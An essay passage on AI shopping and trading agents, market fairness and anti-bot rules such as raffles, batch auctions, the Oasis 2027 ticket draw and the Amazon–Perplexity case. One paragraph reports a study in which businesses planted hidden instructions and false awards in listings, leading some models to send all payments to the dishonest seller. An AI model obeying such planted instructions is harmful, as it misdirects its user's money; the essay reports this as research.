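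This bias should be easier to fix than a lack of bargaining skill. A customer could tell the agent to collect five offers before choosing, or the marketplace could hold all offers for ten minutes and deliver them together. Developers could also train the bias out of their models, and researchers have begun to test for it. *PriceBench* (2026), a September test of AI booking agents, requires a model to overcome the first-offer effect before trying to measure the model's preferences.

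Newer agents still have related problems. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October audit of AI shoppers, found that they strongly favored whichever option came first. Bansal and colleagues had found that leading models paid little attention to the order of search results, so the bias seems to depend on how an agent receives its options as well as on the model.

### What an agent for everyone would leave unequal

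If everyone had the same good agent, differences in patience, free time and knowledge of prices would matter much less. An agent can haggle over a $12 item for as long as it takes, and it can make offers at noon for a nurse who works nights and is asleep. The Opus deals suggest that equal agents would also keep one side from outbargaining the other through skill alone.

People will not all have the same agent, though, because better models usually cost more to run. Sharp and colleagues count these differences in quality as part of what they call agentic inequality. A fixed fee also favors people who trade more, as it does with fast connections to an exchange. If Opus cost $10 a month more than Haiku and saved $2.50 more per deal, a user would need four deals a month to break even, and many households would never make that many.

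Even equally capable agents would have unequal information about what their owners want. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent's failure to understand what it is told from a person's failure to say what they want. They expect the first problem to shrink as models improve, while the second may persist. Home sellers mostly want a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to explain. Buyers care about light, noise, schools and many other things, some of which they have never put into words. One Anthropic employee discovered, when the goods were exchanged, that his agent had bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned.

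Agents also don't change people's circumstances. A seller who needs cash by Friday will take a lower price than one who can wait until spring, whichever agent negotiates. Agents don't add to the supply of scarce goods either. Shahidi and colleagues note that many employers report several times more applicants than before because AI has made applications easy to write. Each applicant can now apply for more jobs, but there are no more jobs than before, and employers have more applications to read.

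### Losses that people do not notice

People can complain about a bad deal or change agents only if they know the deal was bad, and Project Deal suggests that they often won't know. Employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher, a split that could easily be due to chance.

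The fairness ratings may hide some dissatisfaction. Anthropic describes the ends of the scale as unfair to one party and unfair to the other. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, the ratings for a Haiku agent that paid too much in one deal and charged too little in the next would average out to 4. Employees rated their satisfaction 0.2 points higher with Opus, but the margin of error was about half a point, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

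The 11 employees who preferred their Haiku result may also have been right. They were ranking everything they had bought and sold, and someone could reasonably prefer the Haiku result if that agent found a bike and the Opus agent found only books, even after overpaying for the bike by $10. Price was not all that mattered to them, so their choice doesn't prove that they overlooked a loss.

Still, the employees were unusually well placed to notice, because they saw the results of all four markets side by side, and some could see that the same item had sold for very different prices. Outside an experiment, the owner of the bike would see only that it sold for $38. She would need a second market, or a second agent, to discover that it could have sold for $65.

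In *The Automated but Risky Game*, agents with larger budgets got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. This is partly because a buyer with $90 to spend on a $100 product must get at least 10% off or go without. But some agents with a budget above the list price revealed it when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price. Their owners would have received the product within budget and might never have checked whether they had overpaid. Owners can guard against this by basing the agent's limit on what the product is worth, not on what they can afford.

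Sellers can also influence an agent in ways its owner never sees. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measures how much more a seller can charge for a product with a marketing cue and still have AI shoppers choose it as often as without the cue. For example, if a "bestseller" label offset a $5 higher price, a shopper whose agent responded to the label could pay $5 extra because of it. Some of the same cues worked on different models, so switching agents would not always help.

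The effect of outright deception depended more on the model. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses add false awards or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all of their payments to the dishonest business. The customer would see a completed order whether or not the agent had been deceived.

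*Choose Your Agent* offered participants advice before a move, feedback on a move they had planned, or an agent that moved for them, and found that the kind of help they preferred was not the kind that served them best. Customers' ratings of an agent are therefore weak evidence that it gets them good deals. To find out how good the deals are, a company could run the same negotiations with two different agents, as Anthropic did.

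## Rules that markets and governments have tried

Giving everyone an AI agent would not increase the supply of scarce goods such as concert seats, so sellers, exchanges and governments have mostly tried to change how people compete for them. Some of their rules remove the advantage of speed, some stop one buyer from posing as many, and some remove the profit from reselling. A few give the software to small participants or ban it.

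### Drawing lots for sneakers

In the early 2010s, sneaker sites sold limited releases first come, first served and did little to keep bots out. *Fighting Scalping Bots May Be a Losing Battle for Retailers* (Gordon, 2022) describes how Nike launched its SNKRS app in 2015 and began to raffle its most popular shoes. Entering faster no longer improved a buyer's chance of winning, and Nike had several minutes to throw out suspicious entries before it picked winners.

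This held off the bots until their owners adapted. By 2022, a successful operator might spend thousands of dollars a month on bots, servers, ready-made shop accounts, card profiles, email addresses and services that solve the puzzles websites use to screen out programs. Much of that money went toward identities rather than speed, as theory predicts when a raffle replaces a queue.

If each entry has a 2% chance of winning a pair that resells for $300 more than it costs, an extra account is worth an average of $6 per launch. If a convincing false account costs $10 and Nike catches it after one launch, the operator loses $4 on average. If it lasts ten launches, the operator makes $50 on average. The raffle's fairness therefore depends on how long false accounts last, which can't be determined from Nike's public counts of entries and attempts.

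Gordon doubts that Nike and its imitators have reduced the number of pairs bots buy, and suspects they may only have moved the business from amateurs to professionals. Even so, people who enter by hand have probably gained something, since bots can't take every pair in a raffle as they can in a queue.

Stricter checks hurt some real customers. Walmart announced in December 2020 that it had stopped 20 million automated attempts to buy PlayStation 5 consoles in 30 minutes, and its system then wrongly cancelled many genuine orders. A shop may mistake a customer for a bot because she keeps refreshing the page, has a new account, or lives in the same apartment complex as a suspected bot owner. Nike tells suspected bot users only that they did not win, which makes it harder for bot owners to know they were detected but also means that wrongly rejected customers never learn they were taken for bots.

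Shoe companies could end the problem by making more pairs, but collectors pay partly for scarcity, and a shoe that resells for hundreds of dollars makes an ordinary $125 pair look cheap.

### Trading shares in batches

A stock exchange can stop rewarding tiny differences in speed by using frequent batch auctions, which Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed. The exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, treats them as if they had arrived together, and trades them at a single price.

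Suppose a dealer offers 100 shares at $50.01, and news then makes each share worth $50.10. On an exchange that trades continuously, the first of ten fast firms to react pays $50.01 and gains nine cents a share. In a batch auction, the dealer usually has time to withdraw the offer before the batch closes. If the dealer is too late, the ten firms compete on price for the shares. A bid of $50.05 loses to one of $50.06, so the price ends close to $50.10, and the dealer receives that instead of $50.01.

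Speed still helps when news comes just before a batch closes. But if one firm reacts 100 millionths of a second sooner than another, its lead matters only when the news arrives within a particular 100 millionths of a second, a thousandth of the batch. Dealers who lose less to faster firms can charge everyone else less, though an ordinary investor waits a twentieth of a second on average.

According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, very short batches bring back some of the speed race, while long ones leave prices out of date. Taiwan's stock exchange shortened the interval between auctions in stages, from 25 seconds in 2010 to five seconds by 2014. The market worked better overall with the shorter interval, although results on the accuracy of prices were mixed.

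In 2020 the exchange replaced these auctions with continuous trading. As described earlier, shares in smaller companies then became easier to trade, but individuals who traded them lost more. The auctions therefore seem to have protected individual investors, but they also had drawbacks, since smaller companies' share prices rose and became more accurate after the change. Large companies' share prices became only marginally more accurate. Taiwan's last auctions lasted five seconds, so auctions lasting a tenth of a second might have smaller drawbacks, protect people less, or both.

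European exchanges run batch auctions alongside continuous trading. The European Union's securities regulator found in 2019 that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions took their price from another market. About 80% traded at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices in the continuous market. Because these auctions depend on the continuous market for their prices, they are a poor guide to what would happen if batch auctions replaced it.

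Irene Aldridge, who wrote the survey, is more skeptical of batch auctions than Budish and his colleagues. In her simulation of 20,000 traders, a public exchange with continuous trading produced 52% more total benefit than a batch auction, partly because the auction made even the most urgent traders wait for the next batch. The wait matters much less to a person if each batch lasts a tenth of a second, so her result is a better argument against long batches than against short ones.

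### Speed bumps

IEX, an American stock exchange, delays every incoming order by 350 millionths of a second. The delay helps because IEX watches prices on other exchanges without it, and can update orders whose owners have asked it to follow the market price before incoming orders arrive. The delay does not change which trader's order arrives first, because it applies to everyone.

Suppose an investor has such an order to sell on IEX at the market price of $50, and the price on other exchanges jumps to $50.05. A fast trader immediately sends IEX an order to buy at $50. While the trader's order waits, IEX raises the investor's price to $50.05, so the trader can't buy the investor's shares at $50. The delay is more than four times as long as the average race that Aquilina and colleagues timed in London. But it doesn't protect an investor who has offered to sell at a fixed price of $50.

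NYSE American, a smaller exchange, copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019. An exchange that adopts a speed bump when others don't risks losing business to them, especially from the fast firms that trade the most. Small investors also have little reason to seek out a slower exchange, since Aquilina and colleagues found that the races cost them very little on any one trade.

### Oasis's 2027 tour

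In August 2024, more than 10 million people from 158 countries queued online for about 1.4 million tickets to the rock band Oasis's reunion shows in Britain and Ireland. For its 2027 tour, the band dropped the general sale. Fans had to register by September 17, 2026, answer a question about the band and choose up to three cities, according to *Strict New Rules & Deadlines for Snagging Oasis 2027 Tickets* (Houghton, 2026). They had to register with the email address on their Ticketmaster account.

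The organisers then drew names at random and sent the winners personal codes. Each code worked only in one of nine sale periods spread over three days, so millions of people no longer arrived at the same moment. A code let its owner buy up to four tickets in one city, and the band's site warned that it would exclude duplicate and automated registrations, according to Il Post's *Come si comprano i biglietti per i concerti degli Oasis del 2027* (2026).

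The draw removed the advantage of registering quickly. Speed could still matter a little within each sale period, because a code did not guarantee a ticket. The band question meant to deter bots was probably the weakest defence. Sky TG24's *Oasis, chiuse le registrazioni per biglietti del concerto di Roma 2027* (2026) reports that the form asked which album the band released in 1995. A bot's owner could look up the answer once and enter it on 1,000 forms, and an AI agent could answer without looking it up.

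The rules against multiple entries relied heavily on Ticketmaster accounts and email addresses. Email addresses are free, and American brokers allegedly bought through thousands of Ticketmaster accounts. If Ticketmaster could not tell which accounts belonged to the same broker, the broker got one chance in the draw for each account.

All 42 shows sold out, but Hypebot's *Did the 2027 Oasis Ticket Pre-Sale Learn From Past Mistakes?* (2026) notes that this was never in doubt, and that nobody has published how long buyers waited, how many purchases failed or how many tickets went to unauthorised resale sites. Cunningham's *How to get Oasis 2027 tickets on resale* (2026) reports that some tickets appeared on such sites as soon as the sale began, a few for more than £3,000. LADbible's *Oasis issue warning to fans as 2027 tour sells out in 'brutal' sale* (2026) found others for close to £1,000.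 These listings show that some sellers hoped to get round the rules, but not how many succeeded, because some of the tickets may not have sold and some sellers may not have had a ticket.

Live Nation, the promoter of Oasis's 2025 shows, estimated that up to 4% of the tickets, or around 50,000, had reached unauthorised sites, and planned to cancel them, according to Stereogum's *50,000 Oasis Resale Tickets Are About To Be Invalidated*. The estimate would miss tickets that changed hands privately, and a promoter has reason to prefer a low number. But if it is roughly right, more than nine in ten tickets stayed off those sites even after a first-come, first-served sale, so the 2027 draw had less resale to prevent than the headlines about prices suggest.

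#### Cancelling tickets after the sale

Cancelling tickets bought by bots can hurt fans who bought them from resellers. According to Ticketmaster's *Why are tickets being refunded?*, the company refunded 2025 tickets that it believed bots had bought, invalidated their barcodes and offered the seats again at face value. If a fan had paid a reseller £500 for a £150 ticket, the £150 refund would go to the original buyer, and the fan would have to recover her £500 from the reseller or the resale site. She might also have booked a hotel. The page also includes instructions for buyers who were refunded by mistake.

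#### Luck, friends and the four-ticket limit

A fair draw still disappoints most people. Fans criticised the similar system Radiohead used for its 2025 tour, which did not work very well, according to Il Post. Allowing four tickets per winner also means fewer winners. If 10 million people had entered a draw for 1.4 million tickets and every winner had bought four, 350,000 people, or 3.5% of entrants, would have won. Four friends who all entered would have had about a 13% chance that at least one of them won tickets for the group, compared with 3.5% for someone entering and going alone.

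### Checking papers at the door

A stricter rule ties each ticket order to the person who placed it. For some events, the buyer must bring the ticket, the booking confirmation, the card used to pay, and photo ID matching the name on the order, according to Ticketmaster's *What are lead booker events*. Key Investment Group allegedly used 49 accounts for a single Taylor Swift concert. Under this rule, it would have needed 49 people at the door with the required documents, and its customers would have had to enter with them.

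Combined with a draw, such a check would leave an ordinary fan's AI agent with almost no advantage over a fan who enters by hand. The agent could fill in the form and remember the deadline, but entering early would not improve its chances, and it could not enter as 49 different people.

The check also shuts out some honest fans, such as a person with no passport or driving licence, or a teenager whose mother paid by card. Ticketmaster won't change the name on an order, which is also a problem for fans whose plans change after they buy. Some organisers allow transfers, but on demanding terms. Pulp Live World, a concert promoter in the Philippines, asks for a form, identification from both people and a hand-signed authorisation letter from the original holder. It also asks the original holder to come along, which a fan giving her ticket away because she is in hospital can't do.

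Official resale can exclude people as well. For an Oasis show near New York in 2025, fans needed a US bank account or debit card to resell at face value, according to Consequence. Consumer NZ, a New Zealand consumer group, took up the case of a man who could not use his New Zealand account to sell tickets to an Australian show through Ticketmaster. When the group asked, Ticketmaster replied that it had changed the rule within the past week.

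Resale at face value can also bring back the speed race that a draw removes, because a cheap ticket that appears on a resale site at an unpredictable moment goes to whoever sees it first. The title of IQ Magazine's *Oasis resale tickets ‘snapped up in a millisecond’* is presumably an exaggeration, but a fan whose agent watches the site day and night would have a large advantage over one who checks it at lunch. Courty's proposal avoids this by giving returned tickets to randomly chosen fans.

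### Selling tickets by auction

Ticketmaster began auctioning some concert tickets in 2003. Bhave and Budish compared the auction prices with eBay prices for tickets to the same events. The auctions eliminated resellers' profit on average and roughly doubled what performers earned from the seats. Buyers paid the extra money, which helps explain why artists who want affordable tickets did not adopt auctions.

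Fu has proposed a similar auction that accepts bids over a set period, requires a deposit to show that each bid is serious, and checks identities so that one buyer can't bid under several names. Every winner pays the lowest winning bid. He argues that bidders do best by bidding exactly what a ticket is worth to them, which would make the auction as easy for someone bidding by hand as for someone with an agent.

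That is not quite right. In his example with three seats, described earlier, the winners bid $40, $35 and $25, so everyone pays $25. The third buyer could have bid $21, still beaten the two people who bid $20, and paid $4 less. An agent good at guessing other people's bids might find that saving, which a person would probably miss. If winners instead paid the highest losing bid, $20, she could not lower the price by bidding less, so the agent would have no such saving to find. With thousands of seats, the two prices are usually almost the same, so the flaw matters mainly in small sales.

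Fu also suggests giving some money back to the winners when the price ends far above the minimum. He acknowledges that this can work only as a surprise. If everyone expected $5 back, they would bid $5 more.

### Capping resale prices

A cap on resale prices lets artists keep tickets cheap while cutting brokers' profits. In 2026, Vermont enacted a cap of 10% above face value, and the Washington, D.C., council passed one. Rhode Island, Ontario and more than a dozen countries, including Ireland, France, Italy and Japan, ban resale above face value, according to Shearer. He proposes a nationwide U.S. ban that would also make resale sites liable for helping people sell above face value, because he expects this to be harder to evade than rules for brokers alone.

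A 10% cap on resale prices is looser if it counts the fees a broker paid. Suppose a broker buys a $100 ticket and pays another $27 in fees, the average rate that the US Government Accountability Office found. If the cap allows 10% above the $100, the broker can charge $110 and loses $17. If it allows 10% above the full $127, the broker can charge about $140 and make nearly $13 before the costs of resale. REPS & Company allegedly made about $6.50 a ticket on average, so a large broker might be able to stay in business under a cap that counts fees.

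Supporters of free resale argue that a cap would push sellers onto sites like Craigslist, where fraud is harder to police. Shearer replies that digital tickets are now hard to fake and that banks refund victims. His better argument is that high prices usually lead producers to make more of something, but the extra money from a resold ticket goes to the broker, so the artist has little reason to play another night.

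A cap on resale prices improves a fan's chance of getting a ticket only if the seats that brokers would have bought go to fans. The number of countries with caps is also not evidence that fans there pay less. The Oasis tour offers a rough test, because the band is selling tickets under the same rules in Paris and Rome, where resale above face value is illegal, and in Manchester and Glasgow. If bans work, unauthorised listings should be rarer in Paris and Rome. Demand would have to differ a great deal between the cities to hide a large effect.

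Since 2018, British law has made it an offence to use software to exceed a ticket limit for profit. The offence is narrower than the American BOTS Act as the Maryland judge reads it, because it does not cover a broker who hires people to click by hand. In November 2025 the government announced that it would ban resale above the original price. By April 2026 campaigners feared a delay, and in August Shearer still described Britain as considering a ban. When he wrote, a reseller asking £3,000 for a Manchester ticket would have broken the tour's terms but not a legal limit on the price.

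### Giving small investors algorithms

Prosper gave small lenders automatic tools, and in February 2025 India's market regulator, SEBI, issued rules that let small investors trade by algorithm through their brokers. Each automated order carries a tag that identifies the algorithm. People who write their own program need to register it with the exchange only if it sends more than a set number of orders per second, initially ten. They may also use it to trade for close family. A company that sells an algorithm without revealing how it works must register as a research analyst, and the broker must handle customers' complaints.

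These rules protect small investors from bad software more than from fast rivals. Ten orders a second is far more than a person can place, but too slow to compete with firms that try to beat each other by millionths of a second. An approved algorithm could still help its owner by trading less often or sticking to a loss limit.

SEBI's figures for the year to March 2026 are too early to show whether the rules work, because the rules took effect in stages. They also don't separate out the people who chose to use an algorithm. SEBI could use the tags to compare people who use a particular algorithm with similar people who trade by hand.

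### Banning AI agents from a site

Other companies have tried to keep AI agents out. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has banned AI agents that buy on people's behalf, and any automated process that places orders without human review, unless eBay gives permission. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon, LinkedIn and *The New York Times* also restrict automated access in their terms. The head of product at the social network X threatened to ban users who even experimented with agents.

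A ban like eBay's could help newcomers who lose auctions to last-second bids from programs, but people can also bid late by hand. eBay could protect newcomers more directly by extending any auction that receives a late bid.

#### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Campbell (2026) reports in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* that the dispute became public in November 2025. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

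On August 4, the federal appeals court for the western United States threw out that order. The federal anti-hacking law applies to a person who enters a computer without authorization, so the main question was who uses Amazon's computers when the assistant shops. Comet runs on the shopper's own machine. The assistant takes pictures of the page there and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and the shopper is the one who enters Amazon's site, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason.

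The court also thought the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

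The ruling only ended a temporary order, and the case went back to the lower court. The ruling might not protect an agent that runs on its maker's servers and opens Amazon's pages from there. Amazon can still set its own terms and presumably close the accounts of customers who break them, in which case the shopper, not Perplexity, would suffer the consequences of the dispute.

#### Whom a ban protects

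Some of Amazon's worries are reasonable. In Microsoft's simulated market, hidden instructions led some agents to send all their payments to a dishonest business, and a shop that blocks agents spares its customers that risk. But this only protects people from their own agents and doesn't help people who shop by hand.

People who shop by hand gain from a ban on shopping agents mainly when goods are scarce. If Amazon has 10,000 kettles, an agent that buys one doesn't stop anyone else from getting one. A newly released games console can sell out, but a raffle or an enforced limit of one per household would protect people without banning agents from other purchases. A ban could also keep prices down, because a shop that loses income from customers with agents may charge everyone more. However, Huang and Xiao found no clear increase in what customers without agents paid in their car-rental simulation.

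Amazon has stronger business reasons to object. It sells advertising on its pages, and ads probably have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product. In 2025 it also began testing its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. Since Amazon sends its agent to other shops while barring other companies' agents from its own, it is probably not acting mainly out of concern for people without agents.

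#### Access for agents

Pattison and colleagues want the law to normally let a user have an agent do anything she may do herself on a website. The agent should say what it is and whom it acts for. The site should disclose how it treats agents and restrict them only to prevent a specific harm, in the least restrictive way that works. They argue that existing rules were made for programs that copy websites in bulk, and that blocking agents denies ordinary people the help that the rich get from brokers and personal assistants. One of them, Matthew Boulos, works for Imbue, an AI company with an interest in open access.

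In June 2026, before the August ruling, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a discussion draft of a bill that would govern agents' access to platforms. Senators circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill.

Rules that start from what the user may do have a weakness, because an agent can do a permitted thing far more often than a person can. A fan who may check a resale site as often as she likes might do so five times a day, while an agent that checks every second does so 86,400 times. If a million fans had such agents, the traffic might overwhelm the site. In 2000, an American court acted on a much smaller burden when it stopped a company from collecting eBay's auction listings with a program that made up about 1.5% of the site's daily traffic.

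Even if the site could handle the traffic, fans who checked by hand would almost never get a ticket. If the site instead collected the day's returned tickets and drew names each evening, a fan could send an agent to enter for her without reducing anyone else's chances, so the site would not need to ban it.

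## Should AI agents limit their own advantage?

How AI agents behave matters little when a site sells tickets by lottery. But many sellers still serve whoever comes first, and there the outcome depends partly on how developers have built the agents. An agent can use every advantage it has for its user, or it can hold some back for the sake of people who buy by hand. Some philosophers and economists would rather not leave that choice to the agent.

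### Sending a delegate

Pattison and colleagues want users to be free to send agents anywhere the users are allowed to go themselves. They argue that an agent needs no permission of its own, because it only exercises the user's. They compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't make them, and say that a hospital that blocked the relative would be blocking the patient. They also compare the agent to a web browser, which visitors choose for themselves.

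A film service may forbid customers to lend their passwords to friends, so one could object that it should also be able to forbid lending them to an AI agent. Pattison and colleagues reply to this kind of objection by pointing out that the friend might otherwise have paid for access, whereas an agent would never have been a customer. That answers the film service's complaint, but at a concert the seller gets the same money whoever buys the ticket, and the people who lose are other fans.

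Under this proposal, sites could restrict agents only by the mildest measure that works, and only if its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The examples of good reasons include overloaded servers, fraud and other people's privacy, but not sharing scarce goods fairly, although the list is open-ended. A ban on agents in a first-come, first-served ticket sale would probably fail the test, because a lottery with one entry per person would protect fans without excluding anyone's agent. A seller that couldn't check identities well enough to run such a lottery would probably struggle to recognise agents too.

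Pattison and colleagues do accept bans in places that depend on people. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on a Claude model, began editing Wikipedia and writing new pages. Volunteers flagged it, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues think the ban fits their principles, since hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check pages. Volunteers' time is scarce, as concert seats are, so a similar argument could support reserving a ticket sale for people.

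They also concede that people with weaker agents tend to lose to people with stronger ones. They reply that agents could reduce the power large platforms have over users, and that nobody yet knows whether the new inequality is worse than the old. That is a reasonable answer to someone who wants no agents anywhere, but it offers little to a fan who had no quarrel with the platform and lost a ticket to another fan's agent.

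### Changing the market

"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race," which proposes batch auctions for stock exchanges, attributes the speed race to the exchanges' rules. In its model, if one firm refuses to race, the other firms still take the out-of-date offers, and ordinary investors pay as much as before. Switching to batch auctions would end the race for every firm.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make a similar case about markets full of AI agents in *Virtual Agent Economies*. All of them work at Google DeepMind, which builds such agents. They argue that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for people to step in, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. They also foresee "high-frequency negotiation", in which assistants haggle too fast for any person to follow and the best-equipped users gain the most.

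One of their remedies comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user would get the same amount of a special currency for their agent to spend on shared resources. Suppose two people have 100 credits each and want the last room at a hotel. One would give up 40 credits for it and the other 70. If the second person's agent wins the room for 41 credits, she has the room and 59 credits left. The first person still has 100 credits to spend on something he wants more and would not swap places with her, so the result passes what Dworkin called the envy test. The shoe auction described earlier would fail it, since people with less money would have swapped places with the winners.

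The scheme reduces differences between people who have agents, though Tomašev and colleagues admit that a better agent might still bid more cleverly with the same budget. They also say that people who have no agent, or don't want one in such a market, would probably need an additional mechanism.

Good rules work without anyone's goodwill, but someone has to adopt them, and a seller or exchange may not want to. Ticketmaster earns fees on resale, and NYSE American dropped its speed bump after two years. When two strangers negotiate the price of a bike by text message, there may be no operator to write the rules.

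### An agent for everyone

A third answer is to accept that agents give their users an advantage and try to spread it more widely. Sharp and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in power and results that come from unequal agents, and they divide it into availability, quality and quantity. Availability depends on whether a company sells an agent in someone's country, and on whether that person can afford it and use it in their own language. Quality includes speed, reliability, the ability to reach other services, and temperament. An aggressive agent, for example, may help in a negotiation but do badly in customer service. Quantity helps less when the agents are copies, because they tend to produce the same results.

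Their most ambitious suggestion is "universal basic agency". The philosopher John Rawls held that justice requires a fair distribution of primary goods, the things people need whatever they want from life, such as income and basic liberties. If AI agents are primary goods, everyone should have one that is good enough to be useful, even if some people have better ones. Governments could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. Sharp and colleagues warn that a single government-backed provider could lock people in and weaken competition.

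An adequate agent works well for tasks where one person's result doesn't depend on anyone else's, such as disputing a wrong phone bill or filling in a benefits form. When people race for a limited supply, those with slower agents can end up with nothing. If 100 pairs of shoes go on sale, and 900 people use a public agent that checks out in two seconds while 100 people pay for one that takes one second, the paying customers get all 100 pairs.

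It also does nothing for people who don't want an agent. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that some will refuse one for ethical or practical reasons, and that public services designed around agents could put citizens without them at a disadvantage. They leave open how much inequality in agents is acceptable. Societies already tolerate large differences in access to lawyers, but a rich client can hire only so many, while agents are easy to multiply.

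### "What if everyone did that?"

The remaining position is that an agent should sometimes do less for its user than it could. People often criticise harmless behaviour by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Sydney Levine and colleagues studied this reasoning in *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020). In one of their stories, a new hook lets people fishing in a lake catch far more. A few people can use it safely, but the fish will die out if many do. Participants judged one man's use of the hook more harshly when many others wanted to use it too, although his own catch did no lasting harm.

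This reasoning suits AI agents well because a developer who decides how an agent behaves is deciding for all of its users. One agent that checks a resale site all day does no noticeable harm, but a million of them might overwhelm the site without making any more tickets available. The reasoning still allows most useful behaviour, such as comparing prices, since sellers would have to lower their prices if everyone's agent did this.

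Asking what would happen if everyone did something catches waste and overloaded websites, but it can miss the harm to people who are left out. In the earlier example of buyers paying $8 for an agent, a free agent for everyone would have turned the race into an ordinary lottery, so not much would go wrong if everyone used one. People without agents object because not everyone can.

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath argues that society lets companies take one another's customers because competition tends to give everyone better and cheaper goods. He argues that this permission doesn't cover winning in ways that defeat that purpose, such as polluting a river or exploiting customers' ignorance, even where the law allows it. On this view, an agent that finds a cheaper kettle is competing as intended, but beating a person to a ticket by 58 seconds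 doesn't make tickets cheaper or better.

Heath judges markets by whether they work efficiently and treats equality as a separate matter. He could therefore hardly object to an agent that picks out the good loans before slower lenders see them, even though those lenders end up worse off, because a loan market is meant to send money to sound borrowers.

Survey evidence points to a broader sense of fairness. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler surveyed people in Canada by telephone for *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986). About four in five thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About two-thirds said a queue was the fairest way for a football team to share out scarce tickets. Most of the others chose a lottery, and hardly anyone chose an auction.

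These answers suggest that people think some goods should be shared out rather than go to the strongest buyer. They are weaker evidence of what people think about agents. In the queue that people favoured in 1986, buyers gave up their own time, and everyone has roughly the same amount of that each day. An online queue that software wins in two seconds works very differently. The survey questions were also about how sellers should behave, and someone might disapprove of a greedy shop but see nothing wrong with a buyer who gets help.

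### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. In a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. It may push for a low price and keep its user's budget private, but it should not tell even white lies, which is a higher standard than most people hold themselves to.

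Claude's constitution, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. Claude is meant to weigh factors including how likely, severe and widespread a harm is, and whether it would have happened anyway. By these criteria, an agent could probably justify buying two concert tickets in a fast sale, because the loss to some unknown fan is small and another program would probably have taken the seats. But agents that weigh each purchase separately can approve a million purchases that together leave no tickets for people buying by hand.

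On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Another value, care, includes attention to the people affected and respect for relevant social norms.

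Waiting one's turn is a social norm, but it is hard to say whether an agent breaks it by being fast enough to get to the front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. He considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

OpenAI's usage policies, which bind its customers, are more specific about identity. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that they let a business give its assistant a name and personality but forbid having it deny being an AI. The policies also forbid using OpenAI's models to create fake identity profiles, a ban that seems to cover a ticket broker's invented customers.

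### Five possible norms

Agents could follow several norms drawn from the arguments for restraint and the developers' documents, even where no law requires them. Some make much more sense for one kind of purchase than for another, so each needs to be considered for a loan on a site like Prosper, a concert ticket, a share and a used bike with a negotiable price.

#### Say that you are an agent

This norm matters most in the bike sale. A seller who knows she is dealing with a program can take her time or get help. Disclosure may hurt the buyer, since some people in the bargaining experiments gave up money to avoid dealing with an AI. But the seller has a right to choose whom she deals with, and hiding the agent would help the buyer only by misleading her. The other party's identity matters much less to a borrower or someone selling a share, who gets the same money from a person or a program.

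In loan and share markets, a label on automated activity needs to be visible to the market's operator to be useful. If Prosper had used a tag like the one India requires on small investors' automated orders, researchers would not have had to guess which of its lenders used programs.

A ticket seller could use such labels to count agents, give them a separate queue, or block them. Blocking every labelled agent would reward the agents that pose as people. The disclosure that Pattison and colleagues ask of websites would at least make such blocking public. They also suggest that, where people may browse anonymously, an agent could show that it has a user's authorisation without naming the user.

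#### Treat your user's limits as your own

Some cases are easy because a written rule already sets the limit. If a fan may buy four tickets, she and her agent may buy only four between them. A company director who may not trade shares on unpublished results can't leave the trade to her agent either, even if it learned the results by reading her email.

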